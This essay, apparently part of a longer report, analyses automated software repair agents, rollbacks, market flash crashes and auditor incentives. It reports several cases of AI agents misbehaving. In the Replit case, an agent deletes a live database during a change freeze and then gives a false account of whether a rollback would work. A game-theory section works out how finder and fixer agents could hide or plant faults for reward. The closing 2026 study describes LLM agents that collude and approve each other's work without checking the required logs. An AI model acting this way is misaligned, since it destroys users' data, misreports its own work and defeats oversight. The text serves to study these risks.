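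If companies let such agents act, the agents would share some weaknesses with the older programs. They too would act on readings that can go out of date, and they could not always see what other agents were doing. Out-of-date readings might be a bigger problem for them. An Enactor normally finishes quickly, but the agent in Somarouthu's main example took 13 minutes and 35 seconds to reach a diagnosis, and other agents could make many changes in that time.

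On the other hand, language-model agents can respond to situations that nobody planned for. The Enactors could not restore an empty directory entry because nobody had written a rule for it. A capable agent might have noticed the problem and filled in the entry. It might also have suspected the network rather than the disks when so many of Amazon's storage machines lost contact at once in 2011.

Automatic repair depends on identifying the cause correctly. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (Palcuie, 2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic describes Claude as superhuman at reading logs but prone to confusing correlation with causation. Azure's servers made this kind of error when they misdiagnosed a fault as a hardware problem. Newer models may do better, but a wrong diagnosis from an agent could be harder to spot than one from a fixed rule, because it would probably come with a plausible explanation.

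What fixed rules did is also easier to reconstruct after a failure. Microsoft could explain that clusters being updated hit their safety limit exactly 75 minutes after midnight UTC because there had been three 25-minute waits. An agent might act differently each time. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects agents to handle many incidents well until one is too complex for them and their repairs make it worse. People would then have to understand both the original problem and the agents' changes, perhaps while the agents were still making them. He is responding to Boris Tane, whose company is built on the idea that agents should handle alarms first and call a person when they get stuck. Tane's plan works only if an agent can detect that it is stuck. AWS's lease manager could not detect this and kept retrying for almost two hours until engineers stepped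 in.

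## Why can undoing a change make matters worse?

Many release systems can roll back a repair without human approval. But a rollback brings back the original fault, and because it is also a change to a live system, it can go wrong in the same ways as a repair.

### How a release system decides to go back

A typical system first installs the new version on perhaps 1 per cent of machines, while the rest keep the old one. It then compares the two groups, usually by the share of requests that fail. If the new version does worse by more than a set amount, the system restores the old one. Otherwise it extends the new version to 10 per cent of machines, then half, then all.

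The threshold has to allow for chance. Suppose 0.5 per cent of requests normally fail, and the system rolls back if the new version fails more than twice as often. If the test group handles 10,000 requests, about 50 should fail, and chance alone will almost never push that above 100. If it handles only 200, about one should fail, and a good version has an 8 per cent chance of three or more failures. Waiting for more requests reduces false alarms, but it also gives a bad version longer to do harm. Watching more measures increases false alarms. With 20 unrelated measures, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the system would reject about 18 per cent of good versions.

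Security repairs are particularly likely to cause false alarms because many of them work by refusing requests. If the repaired image library rejects a damaged file that the old one might have processed, a simple monitor counts the rejection as a failure. An attacker who kept sending damaged files might get the system to undo the repair.

### One false alarm, three services

A hypothetical photo website has three services. The image service reads picture files, and its newly released version fixes the header fault. That version also supplies each picture's true size, which the newest version of the album service needs. The new album version also fixes an unrelated fault that let customers open each other's private albums. The print service, which takes orders for prints, relies on the new album version, and all three services are working.

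1. A burst of damaged uploads raises the image service's error rate. The release system blames the repair and restores the old version, which reopens the header fault.
2. The album service asks for picture sizes, gets none and starts failing. The release system rolls it back, which reopens the private albums.
3. The print service can't work with the old album service, so the release system rolls it back as well.
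4. The finder searches the changed code and reports both faults.
5. The fixer writes two repairs, the referee checks them, and the release system sends out all three services again.

One false alarm has caused 12 automatic actions: three rollbacks, two reports, two repairs, two checks and three releases. The website ends up where it started, after a period with two open faults. The first rollback was a mistake, but the other two were correct responses to services that were failing.

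The new releases can go wrong too. If the album service is released before the image service, it fails again and needs another rollback and another release. Each release could also set off a new false alarm. If one false alarm leads to *m* releases, and each has a probability *f* of causing another false alarm, the cascades die out only if *mf* is below 1, much as with induced faults. If *m* is 3 and *f* is 8 per cent, *mf* is 0.24, and the original alarm causes about 16 actions on average. If *m* is 13 and *f* is unchanged, *mf* is 1.04 and the cascades could continue indefinitely. This calculation somewhat overstates the danger, because a false alarm in the print service would not bring down the other two services.

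There seems to be no published account of this whole sequence happening to a finder and fixer. The first step happened in the 2016 DARPA contest, when one team's system removed its own good patches because another service had slowed the machine. The other two dangers have occurred in ordinary software, where rollbacks have spread failures and removed unrelated repairs.

### Knight Capital restores the wrong version

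On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of 45 minutes of unintended trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Their software still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer have stopped when an order was complete.

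In 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, but reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched the old code on. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. The gradual release probably could not have exposed the mistake, because the trading programme that used the flag did not begin until 1 August.

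That morning, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders to the market. Before trading opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

While trying to find the cause, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working. This brought Power Peg back on those servers, and they began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth. By the time Knight stopped the orders, 212 customer orders had produced more than 4 million trades. The SEC found that the removal made the problem worse but did not say how much it added to the loss.

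The old version had been harmless for years only because no orders carried the flag. Removing the new code did not remove the flag from customers' orders, so the old version was now dangerous. Undoing a change can cause the same kind of problem whenever something outside the program has changed since the old version last ran, such as the format of a database or, as on the photo website, another service.

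People made this decision, and an automatic system might have done better. A system that compared servers running the two versions would have found the trouble on the server with the old code. A simpler system that reverted the latest release whenever something went wrong would have repeated Knight's mistake more quickly.

### Repairs that vanish without an alarm

In 2024, some Windows computers lost old security fixes when their owners installed new ones, and unlike Knight's staff, the owners didn't know that anything had been removed. According to NIST's *CVE-2024-43491 Detail*, the US government's record of the defect, it affected only the original 2015 version of Windows 10, which Microsoft still supported in two specialised editions. The problem began with the update of 12 March 2024, and Microsoft didn't correct it until September.

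The affected parts were optional components that owners can switch on. Techzine (2024) reports that Windows silently returned them to their factory settings. Kev Breen of the security firm Immersive Labs told Krebs on Security (2024) that the version numbers the update program checks had moved into a range that triggered a bug, causing the program to mishandle them. Rapid7 (2024) reports that attackers were already exploiting at least some of the reopened faults elsewhere. Owners had to install two updates in the right order to get the repairs back.

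An error-rate monitor would probably have missed this because the old components still worked. A list of installed updates would not have helped much either, since the owners had installed them as instructed. A better test would have been to rerun the old proofs of vulnerability on the live machines, as OpenAI tried with its own patches.

A finder could do that routinely, which would be an advantage over what happened in 2024. But if the fixer then looked only at the source code, it would find the repair already there. It might add a second, unnecessary repair when the actual problem was in the program that installs updates.

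### When withdrawing a repair made sense

Some security repairs should be undone. In January 2018, Intel released updates for its processors to protect against Spectre, a group of faults that could let one program read another's data. Fortune (2018) reports that the updates had taken months to develop, but they made some computers restart unexpectedly. On 22 January, Intel told computer makers, cloud companies and users to stop installing them. Security Boulevard's *More OEMs Pull Spectre Patches As Intel Confirms Reboot Issues* (2018) reports that Lenovo had already stopped distributing them for the affected processors, and that HP and Dell then did the same.

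Microsoft warned that this kind of instability could destroy data, and it released an emergency Windows update that switched off the protection against one variant of Spectre. It left the other protections in place and gave advanced users a setting to turn the disabled one back on. As of 25 January, Microsoft knew of no attacks that used this variant.

Microsoft's decision was reasonable because the restarts were already happening, while the attacks were still hypothetical. It was also much narrower than the album service's rollback, which removed the whole release to get rid of one incompatible feature. But Intel needed time to test a better update, and the decision was safe only if attackers didn't find a way to use the fault first.

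### Attackers can read repairs too

A published repair reveals where the fault was, because anyone can compare the software before and after the change. That information remains available after the repair is withdrawn. Firms have always faced this risk, but exploiting the information used to take a skilled person's time.

In November 2026, Google reported that attackers had automated the work of turning patches into exploits. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a system that compared versions of popular web software whenever a patch came out, then wrote and ran attacks without a person involved. Google found the system on an exposed server that also held victims' data, though this does not prove that the system stole it. Two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen any fully autonomous attacks of this kind in use. It now thinks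 attackers may find it more efficient to pursue patched faults than unknown ones.

After two faults in print-management software were disclosed in August 2026, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day. Attackers, probably also using language models, later targeted the same software in a separate campaign that hit hundreds of organisations.

This changes when a rollback is worth making. Let *h* be what the bad repair costs per hour, *p* the chance per hour that an attacker breaks in if the firm removes it, and *L* the loss from a break-in. On average, the rollback pays only if

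*h* > *pL*

Suppose a faulty security repair costs a firm $1,000 an hour in lost orders, and a break-in would cost $1 million. Rolling back the repair saves money only if *p*, the hourly chance of a break-in without it, is below 0.1 per cent, or about one break-in every six weeks. If an attacker is likely to need only a day, *p* is about 4 per cent, and the rollback saves $1,000 an hour but adds an expected loss of about $42,000 an hour. A release system that uses the same error threshold for every change would remove an urgent security repair as readily as a cosmetic change.

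The danger is smaller when only the firm can see the code. An attacker can't compare two versions of a private program that runs only on the firm's own servers, although the website's behaviour might still reveal something. For open-source software, the repair may be public before most users have installed it.

Firms will face this choice more often as the number of patches grows. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it would affect. The person approving a rollback could easily have the same problem and may have less time to think.

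### What a rollback cannot restore

Returning to an old version of a program does not bring back data that the new version deleted. Restoring the data requires a separate copy, and the firm has to know that the copy exists.

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then told him a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that the rollback had worked after all.

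Replit's documentation already described a rollback that reversed database changes, as The Stack pointed out. The agent may have lacked this information, or may have made up its answer. Either way, an agent's account is poor evidence of whether an action can be undone. The opposite mistake would be worse, because an agent acting on the false assumption that a backup existed might delete the only copy.

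Replit's chief executive said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. Separating the databases is probably the most useful change, because it can prevent the deletion. Even a successful rollback to a saved point discards everything recorded after that point, which on a busy website could include thousands of orders.

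Leaks are even harder to undo. A firm can change a stolen password, but it can't make copied medical records private again. Ghanem proposes reversibility as one of five criteria for deciding how far an agent may act alone. A rollback to a version with a published fault may not meet this criterion. The firm can always reinstall the newer version, but an attacker may copy the records before it does.

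## What do market flash crashes show about machines reacting to machines?

In a *flash crash*, programs owned by many firms react to one another's trades, and a price collapses and recovers within minutes or milliseconds. Knight Capital's loss, by contrast, came from its own faulty software. Exchanges record every trade, so investigators can reconstruct flash crashes more closely than almost any other case of machines reacting to machines, but they still disagree about the causes.

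### How selling sped itself up on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell about 900 points in under five minutes and regained most of that in the next fifteen (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012, *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*). Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint account that September. It focuses on the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index.

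Prices had been falling all day amid worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 PM, a mutual-fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program tried to sell 9 per cent as many contracts as had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the company had once spent more than five hours selling that many contracts with a method that also took price and time into account.

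Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and rarely hold much for long. By 2:41 they held about 3,300 contracts, close to their usual maximum, and they began to sell too. The price fell 3 per cent in four minutes. With few other buyers left, the programs traded largely with each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

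The mutual fund's program counted those trades too. Heavy trading usually means that many people want to buy, so a large seller can sell faster without pushing the price down. That afternoon, much of the trading was the same contracts passing between programs that weren't meant to keep them. The regulators concluded that the fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although the market had not yet absorbed the program's earlier sales.

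An invented example shows how strong this feedback could become. Suppose other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute for their own reasons, and each contract the program sells leads the fast traders to make *m* further trades among themselves. If the program sells a share *a* of the previous minute's total, its sales settle at

10,000*a* / (1 − *a*(1 + *m*))

contracts a minute, as long as *a*(1 + *m*) is below 1. With *a* at 9 per cent:

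| Further trades per contract sold (*m*) | Program's sales per minute |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 990 |
| 5 | about 1,960 |
| 10 | 90,000 |
| 10.2 or more | no limit |

The arithmetic is the same as for induced faults. The real program could not have sold without limit because it had only 75,000 contracts to sell.

At 2:45:28, a safeguard at the futures exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Duffy (2010), who chaired CME Group, the exchange's owner, told the US Senate that trading resumed at 1056.75 and the price rose to 1097 within three minutes. The pause may have given buyers time to arrive, but nobody can know whether the price would have recovered without it.

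Individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices looked wrong, which protected each firm but removed buyers from the market. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000, because the only orders left were placeholders that nobody had expected to be filled. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

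### Was the large seller to blame?

CME Group objected to the emphasis on one customer. Misunderstood Finance (2010), a blog, quotes CME's statement that the mutual fund made less than 5 per cent of all sales during the steepest part of the fall. Golub and colleagues also summarise an analysis by Nanex, a firm that sells market data. According to that analysis, the fund's program offered contracts and waited for buyers, never forced a sale at a lower price, and did most of its selling after the market had reached its low.

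The regulators' figures show the same timing. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts when the price hit bottom and sold the other 40,000 during the recovery, so heavy selling by this program was not enough on its own to make the market fall. But the 5 per cent figure is weaker evidence against the official account than it seems, because a program that sells 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume will have less than 9 per cent of the current minute's volume whenever volume is rising. If volume doubles in a minute, its share is 4.5 per cent, even though it is selling faster than before.

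Nanex blamed a flood of price quotes that slowed the data feeds, which it thought created a separate feedback loop. Some traders would then have been acting on old prices, as the fixer in the filter example acted on old readings. Both critics had something at stake, since CME Group ran the market where the crash began and Nanex sold the kind of data it was analysing.

Academic opinion on the fast traders has also shifted. Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts into six groups. An early version of the research concluded that high-frequency traders did not start the crash, but that their response to the selling made prices more volatile. The later journal version, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, also titled *The Flash Crash*, emphasises instead that these traders did not change their behaviour when prices fell. Both can be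 true, because a program that always sells once it holds 3,000 contracts is harmful only when there are few buyers.

In 2015, US prosecutors named another suspect in the crash, Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. He had used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a crime called spoofing. The orders gave human and automated traders a false signal that heavy selling was coming. On the day of the crash, his orders were at times worth about $200 million. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.

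His guilty plea established that he broke the law, but not that he caused the crash. He had switched the program off by about 2:40, before the steepest fall, and had used it on many other days when nothing unusual happened. At most, he probably helped reduce liquidity when traders were already nervous.

The feedback described in the official account is plausible, but the evidence does not show that it mattered more than the shortage of buyers. By 2:45, outstanding orders to buy E-minis were worth less than 1 per cent of what they had been that morning. With so few buy orders left, almost any large seller could have pushed the price down.

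### Thousands of smaller crashes

*Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) argues that machines reacting to machines also cause many crashes too brief for people to notice. An earlier draft, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), reports 18,520 sudden rises and falls in share prices between 2006 and 2011. In each, the price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8 per cent in total, within 1.5 seconds.

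Johnson and colleagues thought that markets enter a different state when programs must act within milliseconds. Programs that fast can follow only simple strategies, so many of them may make the same trade at once.

Golub and colleagues found a more mundane explanation in US market rules. The rules normally make an exchange send an order elsewhere if another exchange has a better price. A trader can mark an order as an "intermarket sweep" to have the exchange fill it immediately, but must also send orders to match the best price at every other exchange. Because the rules protect only the best price at each exchange, a large sweep can use up one exchange's whole queue of orders, at worse and worse prices, while better offers remain further down the queues elsewhere.

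On 7 October 2008, the price of Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6 per cent in less than 400 milliseconds and then went straight back up. The fall consisted of 58 trades, and the last 57 were all marked as sweeps. Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 such events from four especially volatile months. They traced about 68 per cent to sweeps and could not classify 28 per cent. Their method identifies the type of order but not why somebody sent it, so some of the sweeps could still have been reactions to other machines.

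Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, looked for the same kind of event in 100 heavily traded US shares. They found 526 in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. A third of the 2021 events happened on 28 January, nearly all of them in American Airlines shares, when investors who had bet against certain companies had to rush to buy the shares back.

Henrichs and colleagues found that the biggest price jumps tended to come with little trading, whereas machines copying one another should produce a lot of it. The difference between the best buying and selling prices had also begun to widen before the jumps started, and most jumps happened just after the market opened or closed, when orders are sparse. They conclude that traders probably cancelled orders, leaving a gap in the prices on offer, and that an ordinary order then moved the price across that gap. The effect would be the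 same whether people or machines had cancelled the orders.

This explanation is better supported for most of these events, but it doesn't rule out Johnson's. A program may cancel its orders in response to another program's cancellations, and Henrichs and colleagues lacked the full record of orders that could show this.

### The Treasury market finds no culprit

Something similar happened on 15 October 2014 in the market for US government debt, which is far larger and busier than the market for any single share. Between 9:33 and 9:45 AM, the yield on ten-year bonds (the annual return a buyer gets, which falls when the price rises) dropped by 0.16 percentage points and then recovered. Yields had moved more within a day only three times since 1998, each time after a major policy announcement. The only notable news this time was a slightly disappointing retail sales report an hour earlier.

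Staff from the U.S. Department of the Treasury and four other US agencies studied individual trades for *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015) and found no single cause of that day's 12-minute price swing. They could not trace the swing to any large trade, and no group of traders changed its overall holdings much during it. Trading never stopped, and volume reached a record.

The staff found that the market had become fragile. In the hour before the price moved, the amount on offer at the best prices fell sharply. Banks then widened the gap between their buying and selling prices and for a while offered almost nothing for sale, while high-speed firms kept the gap narrow but offered smaller amounts. A burst of cancelled orders also slowed the futures exchange's computers just before the price moved. Firms traded with themselves more than usual, with two of a firm's own programs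 taking opposite sides of a deal. The staff could not say whether the cancellations or the self-trading had contributed.

A firm can reasonably offer to trade less when a market is unsettled, but the market becomes fragile when many firms do so at once. If a finder and fixer failed in the same way, with each action reasonable on its own, someone with a complete record of what both agents did might still find no single bad patch to blame.

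### Halts that got in the way of recovery

After the 2010 crash, US regulators added automatic pauses for individual shares. The first version, from June 2010, stopped trading in a share for five minutes after its price moved sharply, according to an SEC bulletin. In 2012 the SEC approved a more elaborate system of price bands.

Under the bands, a large company's shares may not trade more than 5 per cent above or below their average price over the past five minutes. The limit is 10 per cent in the first 15 minutes of trading, when prices normally move more. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for at least five minutes.

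The bands worked well enough when one share at a time moved sharply. Their first market-wide test came on 24 August 2015, when US shares plunged at the opening after falls abroad. In a New York Stock Exchange study, *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016) counted 1,278 halts that day, compared with 39 on a typical day. More than 60 per cent of them stopped prices that were rising.

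This was partly because most of those upward halts came after 9:45, when the bands had narrowed. If we assume for simplicity that a price can move by one full band between halts, it can fall from $100 to $81 in two steps of 10 per cent, but it needs five steps of 5 per cent to get back.

Halts also disrupted trading in products that were not halted. More than 80 per cent of the halts affected exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. A *market maker*, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell, normally values a fund using the prices of the shares it holds. When some of those shares stopped trading, market makers were less sure of the fund's value and offered to buy less. Some of their programs shut down, probably because they wrongly classified the extreme prices as faulty data. This made prices more extreme and led to more halts.

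Funds whose prices depended on the same signal were the most likely to pause trading on August 24, 2015. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016) sorted 926 funds by how closely they normally followed the S&P 500. Funds in the quarter that followed it most closely were 21 times as likely to pause as those in the quarter that followed it least. This was partly because their trading surged more and they lost more of their standing orders, but the link remained after the economists controlled for both.

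A separate breaker, which stops the whole US market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent, did not trip, though perhaps it should have. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the summary of an SEC study, explains that the official index used the previous Friday's price for shares that had not yet opened on their home exchange. The index therefore fell only 5.2 per cent, while the largest fund that tracks it fell 7.8 per cent. Even though the breaker did not trip, some market makers told the exchange's researchers that they held back because they feared it would, leaving them unable to sell what they had bought.

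The New York Stock Exchange had an interest in defending its own rules, including the slow manual openings that kept some prices out of the index. In its study, the exchange still acknowledged that the number of trading halts slowed the recovery. It also judged that the price bands probably reduced volatility to some degree, though this cannot be tested by rerunning the morning without them.

### China's breaker lasts four days

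China's market-wide circuit breaker did worse. China introduced it at the start of January 2016, according to *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016) from BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies moved 5 per cent, and for the day if it moved 7 per cent.

The circuit breaker closed the market on 4 January, its first day of use, and again on 7 January. The second time, DW reports, prices reached the 7 per cent limit one minute after trading resumed from the first pause. The trading day lasted less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

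Investors who expect a market to close have a reason to sell before it does, and their selling brings the closure nearer. In China, once prices had fallen 5 per cent, a further fall of two points would lock investors in overnight. In the US, the first two thresholds are six points apart, at 7 and 13 per cent. China's limits were also low for such a volatile market. BOFIT notes that they would have stopped trading 20 times in the previous summer alone.

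A spokesman for the regulator said that the circuit breaker had done more harm than good but was not the main reason for the fall, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). That is probably fair, because a six-month ban on sales by major shareholders was about to expire, which gave other investors a separate reason to sell first.

The E-mini's five-second pause in 2010 was too short to trap traders in their positions, and few could have seen it coming. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to adopt such brief pauses in every market, under uniform rules. The Chinese case is consistent with that advice, but it shows that a pause can cause selling when traders see it coming and could lose money by being unable to trade.

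### Would AI traders behave alike?

Most trading programs in these events followed fairly simple rules, but central banks have begun to ask what happens when traders rely on AI models that learn. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models or data could take similar positions and then react alike in a crisis, making it worse. It also warned that a model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. Neither warning described a crash that had already occurred.

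However, a 2025 Federal Reserve staff paper by Hansen and Lee found that language models copied other traders less than people did and relied more on their own information. The paper repeated classic experiments on herd behaviour, using language models instead of people. The models could still be led to follow the crowd when told to maximise profit. The experiments involved single decisions in a simplified game, so they are weak evidence of how thousands of copies of one model would behave when trading at high speed.

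### How far the comparison carries over to software

The closest parallel is between trading volume and the number of fault reports. Suppose a firm gives its fixer more computing time whenever the finder files more reports. If the finder concentrates on recently changed code, more patches will lead to more reports, including duplicates and trivial variants, and those reports will lead to more patches. Both agents would look productive while the software barely improved. In the 2010 crash, a selling program that tracked how many contracts buyers kept, rather than how many changed hands, would have slowed its sales. The equivalent measure for a firm is how many faults stay closed.

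Shared signals could also make fixers act at the same time. One published report about a popular library can reach hundreds of firms' fixers on the same day, just as one index moved hundreds of funds. If the fixers all install a new version at once and it fails, the firms will all roll back at about the same time.

Speed is less of a problem for software than for markets. In the 2025 DARPA contest, a patch took 45 minutes on average, which is longer than the E-mini's entire collapse and recovery. People who are watching therefore have time to step in. But bad patches can take much longer to show up than bad trades, so someone who checks after an hour may see nothing wrong.

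Each share has one market price, and every trade can move it for everybody. Most patches affect only one part of a program, so a disturbance in software should usually spread less far. However, software lacks the market's main source of recovery. When a price falls too low, traders can make money by buying, which is how the E-mini recovered within minutes. Nobody profits in the same way from fixing broken code, and the people most likely to be drawn to broken code are attackers.

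Mistaken trades are also easier to reverse. Exchanges could cancel the absurd share trades of May 2010 because they had a record of both sides and the shares still existed. But CME Group reports that none of that day's trades in share-index futures were cancelled, so anyone who sold those futures at the bottom kept the loss. Prices also don't always return quickly. In most of the brief price jumps that Henrichs and colleagues studied, the price stayed near its extreme for at least the first few trades. Still, lost money can be repaid later, whereas a leak of customer records can't be undone.

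A software firm that runs both a finder and a fixer has an advantage over the traders of 2010 because it can inspect and halt both agents, whereas no trader could see or stop the other traders' programs. The two agents would also have little reason to rush to act before a halt, as China's investors did, unless the firm rewarded them for the number of patches they finished.

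## Can a finder and a fixer come to hide faults together?

How a firm scores its agents can also affect what they report. Managers like to see few open security findings, so a firm might give both its finder and its fixer higher scores when fewer findings are open. Every new report would then lower both scores, and the easiest way to keep them high would be to report nothing. A developer can train a model on such a score or include it in the model's instructions, and either can change how the model behaves.

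### When silence pays

Suppose that in each round the finder detects a gap in the fixer's latest patch, and the fixer detects an older fault that the finder missed. Each agent can report what it detected or stay silent. Both start the round with 10 points and lose 3 for every open finding, so one report leaves each agent with 7 points and two reports leave each with 4. Each agent scores higher by staying silent, whatever the other does, so they don't need an agreement to both stay silent.

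Now the firm adds a bonus of 4 points for each report. The table gives the finder's points first.

| | Fixer reports | Fixer stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Finder reports | 8, 8 | 11, 7 |
| Finder stays silent | 7, 11 | 10, 10 |

Reporting now earns each agent more whatever the other does. It earns 8 points instead of 7 if the other agent reports, and 11 instead of 10 if the other stays silent. If the agents met only once, both would report and get 8 points each, although they would each get 10 if both stayed silent.

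In a closed loop, they meet again every round. Suppose each agent stays silent until the other reports something, and reports everything from then on. The first to report gains 1 point immediately but loses 2 points in every later round, because both agents now get 8 instead of 10. If the chance of another round is always *δ*, an agent can expect *δ*/(1 − *δ*) more rounds, so silence is worth keeping up when

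2*δ* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 1

which means when *δ* is at least one third. In a loop that runs around the clock, *δ* is close to 1, so a bonus that would work for a single meeting can fail.

Rare audits make silence less rewarding. Suppose an outside auditor examines one round in 50, finds whatever the agents have hidden, and takes 100 points from each agent that stayed silent. A silent agent then loses an average of 2 points a round, which lowers the value of silence from 10 to 8. The agents could also get 8 by reporting, and whichever reports first gets 11 points in that round, so the silence should break down. An auditor who notices only half of the hidden faults would have to audit twice as often, and one with the same blind spots as the two agents would not deter them from hiding faults.

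The firm could also raise the bonus. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole worked out how large such a reward has to be. In his model, an owner hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes obtains evidence about the worker and can hide it but not forge it. The worker may offer a bribe to keep it hidden. Tirole showed that the owner loses nothing by choosing contracts that give the two no reason to make such a deal. Under these contracts, the supervisor must earn at least as much from revealing the evidence as the worker would pay to suppress it.

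In the example, the finder and the fixer each lose 3 points from a report, so with a bonus of 6 points the pair would gain nothing by staying silent.

### When finding pays too well

A proof of vulnerability resembles the evidence in Tirole's model, because a finder can withhold it but a good referee will reject a fake. Unlike in Tirole's model, a fixer can plant a real fault, and the proof of that fault is then genuine. If the bonus is above 6 points, the pair profits from every planted fault it reports. If the fixer closes the finding before the round ends, so that neither agent loses points for it, even a small bonus makes this profitable.

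A firm that rewards activity makes this worse. Suppose the finder gets a point for each fault it finds and the fixer gets one for each fault it repairs. A genuine fault takes an hour to find and an hour to repair, while an obvious planted one takes three minutes to find and three to repair. If the fixer leaves an obvious mistake in every patch, each agent can earn 10 points an hour instead of one every two hours. Every repair creates a new fault, so the queue never empties, although the firm's records show prompt repairs.

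The firm could refuse to reward the finder for faults in recent patches, but the finder would then have no reason to look for induced faults, which can keep a loop going indefinitely. It could instead deduct points from the fixer for each induced fault, but the fixer would then benefit if the finder didn't report them. Nobody seems to have published a case of a finder and fixer planting faults for reward.

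### Auditors who depended on the factories they checked

The evidence is much better for inspectors who are paid by those they inspect. Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit yearly audits of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor could win business by being lenient. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. Many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements they reported.

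Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They left about half of 473 factories in the old system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated 20 per cent of the readings on unannounced visits, and in the second year the more accurate auditors earned more.

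Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for particulates (fine solids in smoke), with 73 per cent of factories at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. The engineers measured only 19 per cent in that range and found 59 per cent over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

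The new arrangement cut false reports of this kind by about 80 per cent. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest factories. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from more honest auditors joining the trial.

The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment, central payment and repeat visits each contributed. In a separate part of the project, the researchers tested more frequent checking on its own by roughly doubling government inspections, from two to four a year. Preliminary results in their report for the funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), show that inspectors cited more violations but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers think this was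 because several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty.

A finder is in a similar position to the old auditors if the team that ships the fixer's patches also chooses the finder and can replace a strict one with a lenient one. After a few replacements, the team would have a finder that reports little, even if the finder had no information about this arrangement.

### How two reviewers learned to skip the evidence

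*Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) showed that language models can also start approving each other's work without bribes or instructions to cheat. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and builds on it.

Two agents work together for ten episodes and remember everything. In each episode, both complete a task, such as deciding whether a piece of code has a bug, and then judge each other's work. Each agent may accept its partner's work only if it has received the partner's complete work log. But the agents can exchange only about 1,000 characters, and a log usually has between 3,000 and 17,000, so under the rule they must reject the work.

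The reward, however, encourages agents to accept each other's work without checking the log. An agent earns 10 points when its verdict on its partner's work is correct. The work was right in 87 per cent of episodes, so accepting it without checking the log earns 8.7 points on average, while rejecting it earns 1.3. Across ten models, both agents accepted each other's work without checking the log at least once in 93.6 per cent of runs.

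The agents followed the rule in the first episode, then learned from the feedback that their rejections were usually wrong. One wrote in its private notes, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and accepted in the next episode. Of 100 agents running the model Qwen3.6, 98 wrote a note that loosened the rule before they first broke it.

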